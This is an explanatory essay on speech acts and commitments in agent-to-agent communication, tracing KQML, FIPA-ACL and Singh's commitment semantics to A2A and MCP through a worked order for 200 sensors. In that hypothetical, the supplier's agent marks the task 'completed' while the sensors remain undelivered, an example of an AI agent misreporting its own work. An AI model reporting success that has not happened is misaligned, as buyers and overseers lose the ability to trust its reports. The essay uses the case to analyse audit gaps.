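# Typed messages and explicit commitments in agent-to-agent protocols

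## Background: speech acts, agent languages and public commitments

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with some independence. It looks things up, calls other software and deals with agents that other organisations run. To communicate, agents need a protocol, which is an agreed format for messages. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data, and Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could find one another and exchange work. Both protocols carry free text and structured data, but neither records whether a message is an assertion, a proposal or a promise.

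Agent languages of the 1990s did record this. Their designers used typed messages, whose parts follow a declared format that software can check, and labeled each message with the kind of act it performed. Later researchers kept the labels but redefined each one by the public obligation it creates. Both ideas bear on how much an outsider, who sees the messages of today's agents but not the inside of their programs, can learn about the agents' honesty. Both also require somebody to define every field that software can check, and agents to fill it in correctly.

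### Speech acts

A speech act is something a person does by saying something. A courier who tells a customer "Your parcel is at the depot" asserts a fact. A customer who answers "Please leave it with my neighbour" makes a request, and a courier who says "I'll bring it by Friday" makes a promise. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use speech to order, warn, bet and promise as well as to describe the world. In 1969, John Searle set out the conditions for successfully making a request or a promise.

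Philosophers in this tradition distinguish a speech act's content from its force. The content of the courier's promise is delivery by Friday, and its force is that of a promise rather than a guess about the schedule. Words alone often don't determine the force. The *Speech Acts* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a forecast or an order. Harris, Fogal and Moss use "He should be here by now", which can assert that someone is late, blame him for it or send a colleague to fetch him. Even explicit wording doesn't guarantee that an utterance has the force it names. The encyclopedia points out that someone who mumbles in his sleep that he hereby promises to climb the Eiffel Tower has not made a promise.

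### KQML and FIPA-ACL

Software can record a message's force in its own field, which is easier than conveying it through tone of voice. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which came out of a US defence research programme around 1990, did this with a verb at the head of each message. To pass on a fact, an agent sent a "tell" with a sender, a receiver and the fact itself. Such a verb is called a performative, a machine-readable label for the speech act the message performs. Jason, a platform for programming agents, still implements a set of KQML's performatives.

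The second language came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a Geneva association of companies and universities with 56 members in 17 countries at the start of 2000. A preliminary library of acts from FIPA (2000) lists 22 performatives for its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, among them inform, request, agree, refuse and propose. One of its examples concerns a workshop. A scheduling program, i, asks a robot, j, to deliver a box, and the robot agrees but gives the job low priority. The robot's reply has these parts:

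| Field | Value in the reply | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| performative | agree | the speech act |
| sender | j | the robot |
| receiver | i | the scheduler |
| content | j delivers box017 to location 12, 19; order567 has low priority | the action, and a qualification the robot attaches to it |
| in-reply-to | order567 | the tag that the scheduler put on its request |
| protocol | fipa-request | the pattern of messages that the exchange follows |
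| language | FIPA-SL | the formal language of the content field |

Other examples also have an ontology field, which names a shared vocabulary with fixed meanings, such as the "fruit-market" vocabulary that supplies the terms "plum" and "price". Because the fields are separate from the message content, a logging program that cannot interpret terms about boxes can still determine that j has agreed to something i asked for, and which request the answer belongs to.

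### Meaning as belief

FIPA also gave every label a formal meaning and required any agent that used a label to use it in that meaning. For "inform", with sender i, receiver j and a proposition p, the definition runs:

Precondition: Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼp ∨ Uifⱼp)

Intended effect: Bⱼp

Bᵢp means that i believes p. Bifⱼp means that j believes either p or its opposite, and Uifⱼp means that j leans one way or the other without being sure. In words, the sender believes p, does not believe that the receiver already has a view on p, and intends the receiver to come to believe p. FIPA adds that whether the receiver does so depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

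The clause about the receiver's prior beliefs comes from treating speech as planned action, where an agent has no reason to pursue an effect it thinks has already been achieved. This can be awkward when, for example, a seller repeats an agreed price at the close of a negotiation so that both sides have it on file. The seller already believes that the buyer knows the price, so the message breaks the precondition.

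The definition of "agree" is a more serious problem for anyone interested in promises. FIPA's library defines it as a kind of inform, in which the robot tells the scheduler that it intends to make the delivery once the stated condition holds. The definition doesn't oblige the robot to do so. If the robot drops the intention an hour later, its message was still correct when it was sent. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, observed that neither KQML nor FIPA-ACL had any commissives, acts that bind a speaker to a course of action, and added two to an experimental language of his own.

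Wooldridge's main concern was testing whether a program conforms to an agent language. The format of its messages is trivial to check, but checking their meaning requires a proof that whenever the program sends "inform p", it satisfies the message's precondition, which is about belief. Wooldridge concluded that nobody could carry out this proof, because nobody knew how to attribute mental states of FIPA's kind to programs in general. In a follow-up, *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (2000) argued that a better definition would have to let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms.

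His own solution was to replace belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed computing. A program knows p if p holds in every state of the whole system in which that program has the same memory contents and is at the same point in its code. This definition is precise and applies to any program. For example, if a controller sends "the tank is empty" from only one branch of its code, an engineer can try to prove that the program never reaches that branch while there is water in the tank. But the proof requires the code of all the programs in the system, which a customer dealing with another firm's agent will not have. Knowledge in this sense also implies truth, so a program that passes on a false reading by mistake counts as a violator, just as one that lies does.

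The computer scientist Munindar Singh took the objection further in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), arguing that even full knowledge of how an agent works does not determine a unique set of beliefs and intentions under then-current theories of what those are. If he is right, access to the code would not fix FIPA's definitions, because the problem is conceptual as well as one of trade secrecy. FIPA also assumed sincerity. In a footnote in its library, it concedes that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information. It puts such cases outside the scope of the specification, although they are ordinary among agents that bargain with one another.

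### What belief-based definitions are good for

*Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) explains in detail why some researchers defined speech acts in terms of beliefs. They wanted one planning system to handle both speech and other actions. A planner chains together operators, each with preconditions and effects, until it reaches a goal. If informing someone of p makes them believe p, and requesting an action makes them want to do it, then a program can work out that it can get a door opened by asking the person standing next to it.

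The approach also produces definitions that can be combined. Cohen and Perrault treated a question as a request to inform, and "Ask Tom to open the door" as a request to make a request. Their first definitions did not combine correctly, so they revised them until they did. A list of labels with no inner structure would need a separate entry for each combination.

The belief-based account also helps the study of deception. In Cohen and Perrault's analysis, a successful liar needs three levels of belief, because the liar believes p and believes that the hearer believes that the liar believes the opposite. A hearer who suspects the lie needs a fourth level. *Speech Acts and Rationality* (Cohen and Levesque, 1985) uses a related theory to distinguish insincere or joking imperatives from real requests. It is hard to see how to define a lie without some such vocabulary. The belief-based account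 remains useful for designing agents and for describing what goes wrong in them. Strangers cannot enforce it as a standard, but Cohen and Perrault did not offer it as one. They considered only cooperative conversations about a shared task, and said that they were not trying to model obligations.

### Meaning as commitment

Singh proposed instead to define each speech act between agents by the commitments it creates. In his examples, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge, whatever the person believed or intended at that moment.

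A commitment is a public obligation of one party, the debtor, to another, the creditor, to bring something about if a condition holds. The condition is the antecedent, and what the debtor then owes is the consequent. The usual notation lists the four in that order:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

A shop that offers a lamp for 40 euros creates the commitment C(shop, customer, customer pays 40 euros, shop delivers lamp). Once the customer pays, the commitment becomes unconditional and is written C(shop, customer, true, shop delivers lamp), because the condition "true" always holds. Delivering the lamp discharges the commitment. In other cases, the parties may cancel it or pass it on.

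Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008) gives rules for reasoning with this notation. For example, a pharmacy commits to deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver on payment. This step needs an extra assumption because, read strictly, "pays and shows a prescription" requires both at the same moment. A designer therefore has to stipulate that a prescription shown on Monday still counts when the customer pays on Tuesday. Another rule excludes empty commitments, such as one that the light will be on if the light is on, so an agent cannot fill its record with promises that require nothing of it.

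Promises fit this scheme easily. Assertions take more work, and here Singh's 1999 paper borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks makes three claims that a listener may challenge. For an assertion they are that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is entitled to make it. Singh turned each into a commitment. When x informs y of p:

- **Truth:** C(x, y, true, p)
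- **Sincerity:** C(x, y, true, x believes p)
- **Entitlement:** C(x, G, true, if x informs y of p, then p)

G is the group or institution within which the two agents interact. Singh's 1999 formulas have no place for an antecedent, so "true" stands in for it here. x makes the entitlement claim to the whole group because the claim concerns x's standing as a source, namely that when x says such a thing in circumstances like these, it is so. For a promise, the three claims are that p will come about, that the speaker intends it, and that the speaker is able to bring it about. A request would commit the receiver to act, but one agent should not be able to bind another merely by asking. Singh therefore normally requires the receiver to accept first, unless it has already undertaken to honour requests of that kind.

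Definitions like these let an observer track who owes what to whom and judge each agent by whether it met its commitments. If a protocol specifies only the order of messages, an observer can check that "accept" followed "offer", but the protocol cannot express that the shop now owes the buyer a lamp.

According to Singh, an observer can check the truth claim against the facts and the entitlement claim with whatever authority runs the group. The sincerity claim is nearly as hard to test as FIPA's precondition, unless an agent reveals its insincerity, for example by telling two parties contradictory things at about the same time. Singh concluded that agents cannot rely on the sincerity claim in open environments. But because x has publicly committed to being sincere, others can hold x to that commitment if evidence of insincerity turns up.

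By 2011 most of the field had accepted this view. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) gathered position statements from nine researchers, who agreed that FIPA's definitions do not suit open systems and that commitments are an important part of any replacement. They disagreed about how much commitments can achieve. Frank Dignum thought the new approach had moved the problem elsewhere, because anyone can now see what an agent has committed to, but nothing connects the commitment with what the agent will do. Amit Chopra replied that commitments were never meant to provide that connection. He said that a commitment defines what counts as failure, and that some institution must decide whether a sanction follows. Chopra seems right as far as measurement goes, though a creditor may care more about whether the agent will do what it committed to.

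Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis questioned whether asserting a fact creates a duty. A stated fact ought, in a sense, to be true, but they compared this to saying that the meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, which expresses an expectation about what normally happens. Singh responded by distinguishing practical commitments to do something from dialectical commitments to stand by a claim. A stock quote can be a dialectical commitment to what the price is or a practical commitment to sell at that price. The distinction answers part of the objection. It also means that a record has to show which kind of commitment it holds, because an agent can correct a false statement but still owes the goods if it fails to deliver them.

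### Three senses of honesty

In ordinary speech, "honest" can mean asserting truths, being sincere or keeping promises, and anyone checking an agent's honesty has to check these separately. Sincerity means believing what one asserts, or intending what one promises, at the moment of speaking. A courier's agent that reports a parcel at the wrong depot because its database is out of date is sincere but wrong. A seller's agent that believes the stock is gone but claims "three left" is insincere, even if three more turn up in the warehouse that afternoon. An agent may promise Friday delivery in good faith and miss it because of a flood, or promise it with no intention of delivering and then deliver to avoid a penalty.

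FIPA tied the meaning of "inform" to sincerity alone. Its precondition includes the sender's belief in p but does not require p to be true, so an agent that is always wrong but believes what it says conforms perfectly. Of the three senses, sincerity is the hardest for an outsider to check. An outsider can check truth wherever the facts are available, and promise-keeping wherever the promise was definite enough. To be that definite, a promise needs a deadline. Singh's 1999 formula for a promise requires only that p come about "eventually", so the debtor can always say that it has not got round to it yet, and no one can ever establish a breach.

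### Why the old languages faded

Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) used publication counts to trace the decline of agent communication languages in their survey *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, revised in 2026 with newer figures. Papers mentioning FIPA-ACL or agent communication languages peaked in 2003 at about 44 per 100,000 computer science publications, while those mentioning "agentic AI" stood at about 807 per 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. They write that FIPA's standards never reached the scale of the open web.

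Several causes probably contributed. Sender and receiver had to share an ontology, and each new subject required a new one. FIPA illustrates its "not-understood" message with an agent that does not recognise the ontology another agent has used. The Semantic Web, a parallel effort in the 2000s to give web pages machine-readable meaning, had the same problem. Petrova and colleagues attribute its poor adoption to the difficulty of agreeing on ontologies at scale and the cost of annotating data by hand. The content languages were also cumbersome, because developers had to write even simple messages as formulas, in a system whose official meanings involved beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

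Meanwhile, web developers had simpler ways to connect programs. Dignum noted that formats such as SOAP, a standard for messages between web services, already moved information between programs, and that an agent language's extra flexibility justifies its complexity only in open and changing environments. An online shop that calls one payment service in a fixed sequence, for example, would gain little from a theory of speech acts.

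The labels also lost meaning in practice. JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offered message types named after FIPA's performatives but did not implement their meanings. Chopra and colleagues presumed this was because definitions based on mental states are so hard to implement. Singh complained in the same collection that developers often used a single label, FIPA's "inform" or KQML's "tell", for every message, so an observer could learn nothing from it. The commitment-based school did not solve these problems, since its ideas came without the middleware and programming tools that working developers would have needed.

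Petrova and colleagues instead put most of the blame on the agents. The programs of the time could not reason well enough to do anything valuable with a shared language, so nobody had much incentive to put work into one. If weak agents were the main cause, the labels may have been sound but too early. If the main cause was the effort that shared definitions require, an attempt at revival will face the same problem unless something has reduced that effort. Both conditions held throughout the period, so the historical record does not show which mattered more.

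Language models are far more capable than the agents of 2003, and they read free text, so two agents can discuss a delivery without first agreeing on an ontology of parcels. Petrova and colleagues describe this as a shift from meaning in the data to meaning in the models. Singh wrote in 1999 that the type of a message was explicit and that a receiver needed no reasoning to determine it. A model that reads "we can get it to you by Friday if you pay today" has to classify this as a remark about capacity or a binding offer, and it does so within its own computation, where an outsider can't see the result. The seller's model may classify the sentence differently from the buyer's. Both logs will then contain the same sentence but not the commitment C(seller, buyer, buyer pays today, seller delivers by Friday).

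## What A2A and MCP messages state today

Agents that use A2A exchange structured data as well as free text. Every message has an identifier and a sender, and a longer job has a status that the client can look up. Some statuses are close to speech acts, since an agent can mark a job as rejected or as waiting for an answer. In an order for 200 sensors, for example, this structure records part of the deal, and the rest stays in prose.

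### Who runs A2A, and how widely companies use it

In June 2025 Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A that August, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The project froze version 1.0, its first stable version, on 12 March 2026. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs and which also hosts MCP. By November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026).

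The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations supported A2A in April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and that it is in production use in supply chains, insurance and finance. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), from the same month, gives "over 100 technology companies", which may be a narrower count. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A support into their cloud platforms.

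But a supporter may have only endorsed A2A without using it. Marc Dougherty, a developer who likes the protocol and builds tools for it, wrote in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (September 2026) that it "continues to have low usage" and that advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. According to a caption in Rijo's article, 5 of 22 AI firms use it. These reports are compatible with the official figures, because a cloud platform can offer A2A to customers who seldom turn it on. Counting the tasks that agents at different companies pass to one another would be more informative than listing supporters.

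### The parts of an A2A exchange

The client is the agent that requests a task, and the server is the agent that carries it out. The client can see only what the server sends back, not the server's model, tools or plans. Singh and Wooldridge wanted to define meanings for an outside observer in much the same position.

Before any exchange, the client reads the server's Agent Card, a file that the server usually publishes at a standard web address. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1.0 format, the card contains the agent's name and description, its provider, the addresses where it accepts calls, login methods, capabilities and skills. Capabilities are mostly yes-or-no entries, such as whether the agent can stream updates, and a client can test them by trying the function. Skills are described in prose, with tags and sample prompts, and no single call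 can confirm or refute a description such as "fast, reliable sourcing of electronic parts".

The client then sends a message. Its fields compare as follows with those of a FIPA-ACL message:

| FIPA-ACL field | Nearest field in an A2A message |
|---|---|
| performative | none |
| sender, receiver | role, which shows only whether the message goes from client to server or the other way |
| content | parts |
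| in-reply-to | taskId, the job to which the message belongs |
| protocol | none, though every task follows the same life cycle |
| language | mediaType on each part, such as plain text or JSON |
| ontology | none |

A part holds text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data in JSON. Messages also have a metadata field for extra entries and an extensions field that lists the optional protocol additions the message uses. The core protocol has no field for a performative, but an extension could add one.

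The server can answer a quick question with a message. For longer work, it creates a task to track it and generates an identifier for the task. The task's status contains a state, a timestamp and an optional explanatory message. The task can also keep a history of the messages exchanged. Any output, such as a document or a table, goes into an artifact attached to the task.

### Ordering 200 sensors

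Suppose a manufacturer needs 200 temperature sensors at its Lyon site by 18 December 2026. The case resembles one in IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, where a shop's order agent buys stock from outside suppliers' agents. The manufacturer's agent has read the supplier's Agent Card and sends this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "mediaType": "text/plain",
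      "text": "We need 200 TS-4 temperature sensors in Lyon by 18 December. Could you supply them at 15 euros each?"
    }]
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent creates a task, task-81, and sets its state to "input required". In the accompanying text it writes that it can do 200 by the 18th at that price if the buyer pays today, and asks which building they should go to. The buyer's agent pays 3,000 euros through a separate payment service. It then sends a second message with the task's identifier, naming building C and asking the supplier to go ahead. The supplier's agent posts an update to a web address that the buyer's agent has registered for the purpose:

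```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING",
      "timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-4",
        "contextId": "ctx-12",
        "taskId": "task-81",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{
          "text": "Great, we're on it. They should be with you by the 18th."
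        }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

An hour later the supplier's agent sets the state to "completed" and attaches an order confirmation as a PDF. The sensors are still in its warehouse. Someone who later has to work out what the two agents agreed will find the following in the log:

| Item | Where it appears | Can software read it without interpreting prose? |
|---|---|---|
| Which side sent each message | role | yes |
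| Which messages belong to the order | taskId | yes |
| When the supplier reported a change | timestamp | yes |
| That the supplier needed an answer | state | yes |
| What it needed to know | text | no |
| Product, quantity and price | text | no |
| Delivery date and place | text | no |
| The condition about paying today | text | no |
| Whether the supplier promised anything | text, if anywhere | no |

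The buyer's agent could have put the terms in a data part, with entries such as "quantity": 200 and "deliverBy": "2026-12-18", so that software could read the numbers reliably. But A2A accepts any JSON there and defines no names for the entries, so both companies would still have to agree whether "deliverBy" means the date of dispatch or of arrival. In the philosophers' terms, a data part gives a message typed content but leaves its force in prose, because the same data could belong to a price enquiry, a quote or a binding order.

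### Reading task states as speech acts

Task states carry some of the force that messages lack. A server that sets a state tells the client something, and for several states the nearest speech act is easy to name:

| Task state | What it means | Nearest speech act |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | the server has acknowledged the task | acknowledging a request |
| working | the server is processing the task | reporting progress |
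| input required | the server needs more information | asking |
| authorisation required | the server needs the client to authenticate | asking for credentials |
| completed | the task finished successfully | reporting success |
| failed | the task ended in an error | reporting failure |
| canceled | the task stopped before completion | reporting that work has ended |
| rejected | the server will not perform the task | refusing |
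| unspecified | the state is unknown | none |

These are typed claims, and some of them can be checked. If the supplier's agent sets a delivery task to "completed" and the sensors never arrive, anyone can tell from the task record and the warehouse's receipts that the report was false, but not whether the agent was sincere.

Promises fare worse. FIPA's library had both "agree" and "refuse", whereas A2A has a state for refusing a job and none for agreeing to one. A task can go from "submitted", which confirms only that the request arrived, straight to "working". For the sensors, an explicit commitment would look like this:

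C(supplier, buyer, buyer pays 3,000 euros, supplier delivers 200 sensors to Lyon by 18 December)

At most, the "working" update identifies the debtor, as the agent that posted it. A task has no field for a creditor. The supplier's system may identify the client from the login, but that information is not part of the task. The update's only typed date is the time it was posted. The text mentions the 18th, but "should be with you" could be a promise or a forecast.

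People can accept an order by starting work, as a carpenter arguably does by cutting the wood for a table someone has ordered. Two companies could likewise write into a contract that "working" counts as acceptance. An outsider who knew of the contract could then tell when the supplier had accepted, but would still have to work out what it had accepted from a question about price, a remark about paying today and an instruction to go ahead.

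The two sources define "rejected" differently. In Google Cloud's reference, a server may reject a task at the start or later, after deciding that it can't or won't proceed. The documentation of the project's Go library, pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), describes a rejected task as one that the server never started. Under Google's wording, a supplier that turns down the sensor order on 4 December and one that accepts it but drops it on 17 December can both mark the task "rejected", though the buyer would think only the second had let it down. The timestamps and history may show the difference if the task's earlier "working" state is still recorded.

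"Completed" can also mean several things. In the sensor exchange, the supplier's agent used it to mean that the paperwork was done. Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are terminal states, and according to the Go documentation, a task in one of them can no longer change. If the sensors arrive on 22 December, task-81 will still be marked "completed", with a timestamp from 4 December. The supplier could instead leave the task at "working" until delivery, which would make the record more useful. A2A allows both practices, so the buyer has to learn which one each supplier follows.

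Only the server can set a task's state. The client can ask it to cancel a task, but cannot mark a task as unfinished or dispute a report of success. According to Ghumare, sending a message to a task in a terminal state produces an error, so a buyer whose sensors never arrived has to open a new task and complain there in prose. The server, as the debtor, therefore keeps the only official record of its own performance. The core format provides signatures for Agent Cards but not for messages or tasks, so that record is unsigned.

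### The same order through MCP

An MCP server offers an agent resources (such as files and database records), prompts (reusable templates) and tools (functions the agent can call). Requests and responses follow JSON-RPC, a general format for calling functions on another computer. A request contains a method name, parameters and an identifier, and the response contains a result or an error.

A supplier could publish a tool named "place_order" that requires a product code, a quantity and a delivery date. The buyer's agent would call it with "TS-4", 200 and "2026-12-18", and the supplier's software could reject a call with no date before any model read it. MCP would then record the terms of the order more precisely than the A2A conversation did. The tool's name works a little like a performative, because a call to "place_order" has a different force from a call to "get_quote". However, each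 supplier invents its own names, so an outsider has to learn them for each supplier.

Typed fields don't settle what the result means. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tool called "book_flight". MCP can check that the request has the right shape, but it cannot ensure that both sides agree on what a booking involves. If "place_order" returns "status": "confirmed", the supplier may have accepted the delivery date or merely logged the order. The fixed form also excludes anything the supplier did not foresee. A buyer who would take 120 sensors now and 80 in January can explain this to an A2A agent in a sentence, but "place_order" has no field for it.

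Since the version of 18 June 2025, MCP has let a server ask the user for missing information in the middle of a tool call, a feature called elicitation. The supplier's server could use it to ask which building the sensors should go to. The reply carries a typed action, "accept", "decline" or "cancel", and is one of the few places in either protocol where a participant's answer has an explicit label. The action applies to the request for information, so a user who accepts has agreed to answer the question, not to buy anything. In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro worked from the MCP version dated 25 November 2025 for *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026).

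Developers sometimes use MCP between agents too. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same system built with each protocol. In that system, one agent writes a software model from a description, two others check its syntax and meaning, and a coordinating agent sends back their corrections until the model passes or the attempts run out. The MCP version was simpler, but the researchers had to program the tracking of conversations and tasks themselves. A2A supplied that tracking, but its implementation was substantially more complex. The study tested one narrow pattern of cooperation and presents its results as design observations. Still, it suggests that A2A's tasks already create extra work for developers, before any labels or commitments are added.

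Some designers use each protocol for the tasks it suits best. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an online advertising standards body, rely mainly on MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

### What two surveys found

Yuan and colleagues (April 2026) examined 18 agent protocols in three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer gives them a shared format, and the semantic layer helps both sides understand them the same way. For each layer, they rated each protocol's support for three features as explicit, partial, or little or none. Thirteen protocols had explicit support for transport, but only A2A, Agora and PXP had explicit support for clarification.

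The paper found explicit support in A2A for eight of the nine features and partial support for the last, verification. It found little or no support in MCP for any of the three semantic features. That seems harsh on clarification, since elicitation lets a server ask a question. A2A's high rating also seems inconsistent with the paper's observation that neither protocol specifies how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. The rating and the observation are compatible if "input required" counts only as support for asking. The state signals to the buyer's software that the supplier has a question, but a model must read the text to find out that the question concerns a building.

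None of the nine features covers whether a message has a performative or whether the protocol records who owes what, so A2A could have earned a perfect score and still left the sensor deal in prose. According to the survey, when a protocol leaves meaning open, developers fill the gap with prompts, wrappers and custom logic, separately in each application. A buyer's firm might tell its agent to treat "we're on it" as a binding acceptance, while the supplier's firm tells its agent to treat it as a courtesy. People close to A2A seem to agree about the gap. In the Linux Foundation's April release, the Cisco engineer Luca Muscariello calls A2A the "syntactic layer" and sees "enormous opportunity" in building richer semantics.

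Kang and Diponegoro examined whether groups of agents could use existing protocols to govern themselves, for example when five agents must decide together whether a system meets a company's compliance rules. They considered six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. None of the five protocols they examined fully supported any of these functions, and none supported voting, preserving dissent or escalation at all.

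A buyer and a supplier have no need to vote, so audit is the function that matters most for the sensors. Kang and Diponegoro define it as a log that reveals tampering and allows someone to reconstruct how the agents reached a decision. Their ratings were:

| Protocol | Purpose | Audit | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | access to tools | partial | has session state and structured tool results, but no log that reveals tampering |
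| A2A | delegating tasks | absent | an optional extension links related calls, without a protected log |
| ACP | structured messages | absent | keeps message histories, without protection against tampering |
| Agent Network Protocol | routing messages | absent | leaves any logging to developers |
| ERC-8004 | identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | partial | the blockchain preserves transactions, but the standard defines no events for reconstructing decisions |

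The difference between the ratings for MCP and A2A is hard to justify. If MCP is rated "partial" for its session state and structured results, A2A should get the same rating for its timestamped states and task histories. Neither protocol protects these records against later changes, so on a stricter reading both would be "absent".

A2A absorbed IBM's ACP in August 2025. In the format that IBM's project published that year, an ACP message has a role and a list of parts, much like an A2A message, and neither has a performative field. Kang and Diponegoro incorrectly write that ACP has typed performatives, namely propose, accept, reject and counter. They may have confused it with another protocol, since Yuan and colleagues list three with the initials ACP.

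The other claim, that A2A introduced extensions in version 1.0.1, in May 2026, is wrong. The A2A project's own page, *Extensions*, describes them in a format older than version 1.0. Its sample Agent Card has a single address field, which version 1.0 replaced with a list, and its sample request uses the method name "message/send", which the Agentic AI Foundation also lists among the features changed in 1.0. The date matters because Kang and Diponegoro emphasize that they found no governance extensions for A2A after more than six months of public availability. Developers had been able to write one since before version 1.0.

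## Adding a speech-act label to each message

If each message in the sensor order had a label, software could tell a quote from a question without interpreting the prose. According to A2A's guide to extensions, anyone can define and publish an extension, including one that adds such labels.

### How an A2A extension works

An extension starts as a document that assigns it a URI (a unique identifier that often looks like a web address) and specifies the extra data agents will exchange and the rules they must follow. Some extensions only add facts to the Agent Card, such as how an agent complies with data protection law. Others add new methods or task states, or restrict what messages may contain, for example by requiring structured data in a given format. An extension for speech-act labels would be one that restricts messages.

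The server then declares the extension in its Agent Card. For an invented label extension, the sensor supplier's entry might be:

```json
"capabilities": {
  "extensions": [{
    "uri": "urn:example:speech-act:v1",
    "description": "Labels each part of a message with a performative",
    "required": true
  }]
}
```

The "required" flag means that clients must use the extension. Under A2A's specification, a client that doesn't declare support for the extension gets an error. The guide advises developers to use the flag sparingly, since it shuts out every client that lacks the extension, and gives message signing as a suitable use. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) document *a2a extension* recommends that merchants' agents set the flag, so that clients know they must be able to pay through AP2.

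Extensions are off by default. To activate one, the client puts its URI in the A2A-Extensions header of a request. The server activates the extensions it supports, ignores the rest, and should list the active ones in the same header of its reply. If the supplier's agent doesn't support labels, the buyer's agent can tell from the reply and decide whether to continue in unlabelled prose. Only the server can use the "required" flag to insist on labels, so a client that wants them can only ask or find another supplier.

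The extra data goes into a metadata field, under the extension's URI, because extensions may not add fields to A2A's core structures or values to its fixed lists. For example, a developer can't put a "performative" field next to "role" or an "agreed" state next to "working". The label has to go in the metadata, as does a note that the supplier has agreed to a "working" task. Agents that don't support the extension should ignore these entries, so old software keeps running but can miss a label without reporting an error.

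Making an extension official takes longer. A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* requires the proposer to open an issue in the main A2A repository, explain why the core protocol is insufficient, and outline a technical approach. A maintainer who agrees to sponsor the proposal then creates an experimental repository for it. To move beyond experimental status, the extension needs a production-quality implementation, documentation, evidence of adoption or interest, and people committed to maintaining it. A2A's technical steering committee then votes, with at least half its voting members present and a majority of those attending in favour.

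Official status would give developers one agreed specification for the labels, but it wouldn't require anyone to use them. A2A's official software libraries may leave out any extension, and any they include must be off by default. The guide's four example extensions cover personalisation, timestamps, tracing and routing, and none of them labels speech acts.

### Labelling the sensor order

The supplier's first reply in the sensor order contains both an offer and a question, so one label for the whole message would be wrong about half of it. A2A lets each part of a message have its own metadata, and the supplier's agent could label the parts separately:

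```json
{
  "messageId": "m-2",
  "contextId": "ctx-12",
  "taskId": "task-81",
  "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
  "extensions": ["urn:example:speech-act:v1"],
  "parts": [
    {
      "text": "We can do 200 by the 18th at that price if you pay today.",
      "metadata": {
        "urn:example:speech-act:v1": {
          "performative": "PROPOSE", "inReplyTo": "m-1"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "text": "Which building should they go to?",
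      "metadata": {
        "urn:example:speech-act:v1": { "performative": "QUERY" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The whole exchange could be labelled like this:

| Message | Words | Label | Another label that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-1, buyer | Could you supply them at 15 euros each? | QUERY | PROPOSE, if the buyer is offering that price |
| m-2, supplier | We can do 200 by the 18th at that price if you pay today. | PROPOSE | INFORM, if this only describes capacity |
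| m-2, supplier | Which building should they go to? | QUERY | REQUEST |
| m-3, buyer | Please go ahead. | ACCEPT | REQUEST |
| m-3, buyer | Building C. | INFORM | none |
| m-4, supplier | Great, we're on it. They should be with you by the 18th. | INFORM | AGREE |

With the labels in the third column, the supplier made an offer in m-2 and the buyer accepted it in m-3. If the supplier's agent had used INFORM for m-2 and m-4, and the buyer's agent had used REQUEST for m-3, the same words would contain no labelled promise. The buyer's agent would still see the INFORM label on m-2 before paying the 3,000 euros, which it does between m-2 and m-3, and could withhold the money until the supplier resends its terms as a PROPOSE.

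### Two recent lists of labels

The labels in the table come from a Cisco paper, *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an "Agent Communication Layer" with a registry of 11 performatives. The paper was first posted in November 2025 and has since been revised.

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Transactional | REQUEST, AGREE, REFUSE, INFORM |
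| Negotiation | PROPOSE, ACCEPT, REJECT, COUNTER_PROPOSE |
| Information | QUERY, SUBSCRIBE, PUBLISH |

The registry also has patterns for the order of messages. In the simplest pattern, one agent sends a REQUEST and the other answers with AGREE or REFUSE. The paper's experiment concerns a second proposed layer, for shared meanings, and doesn't test the labels.

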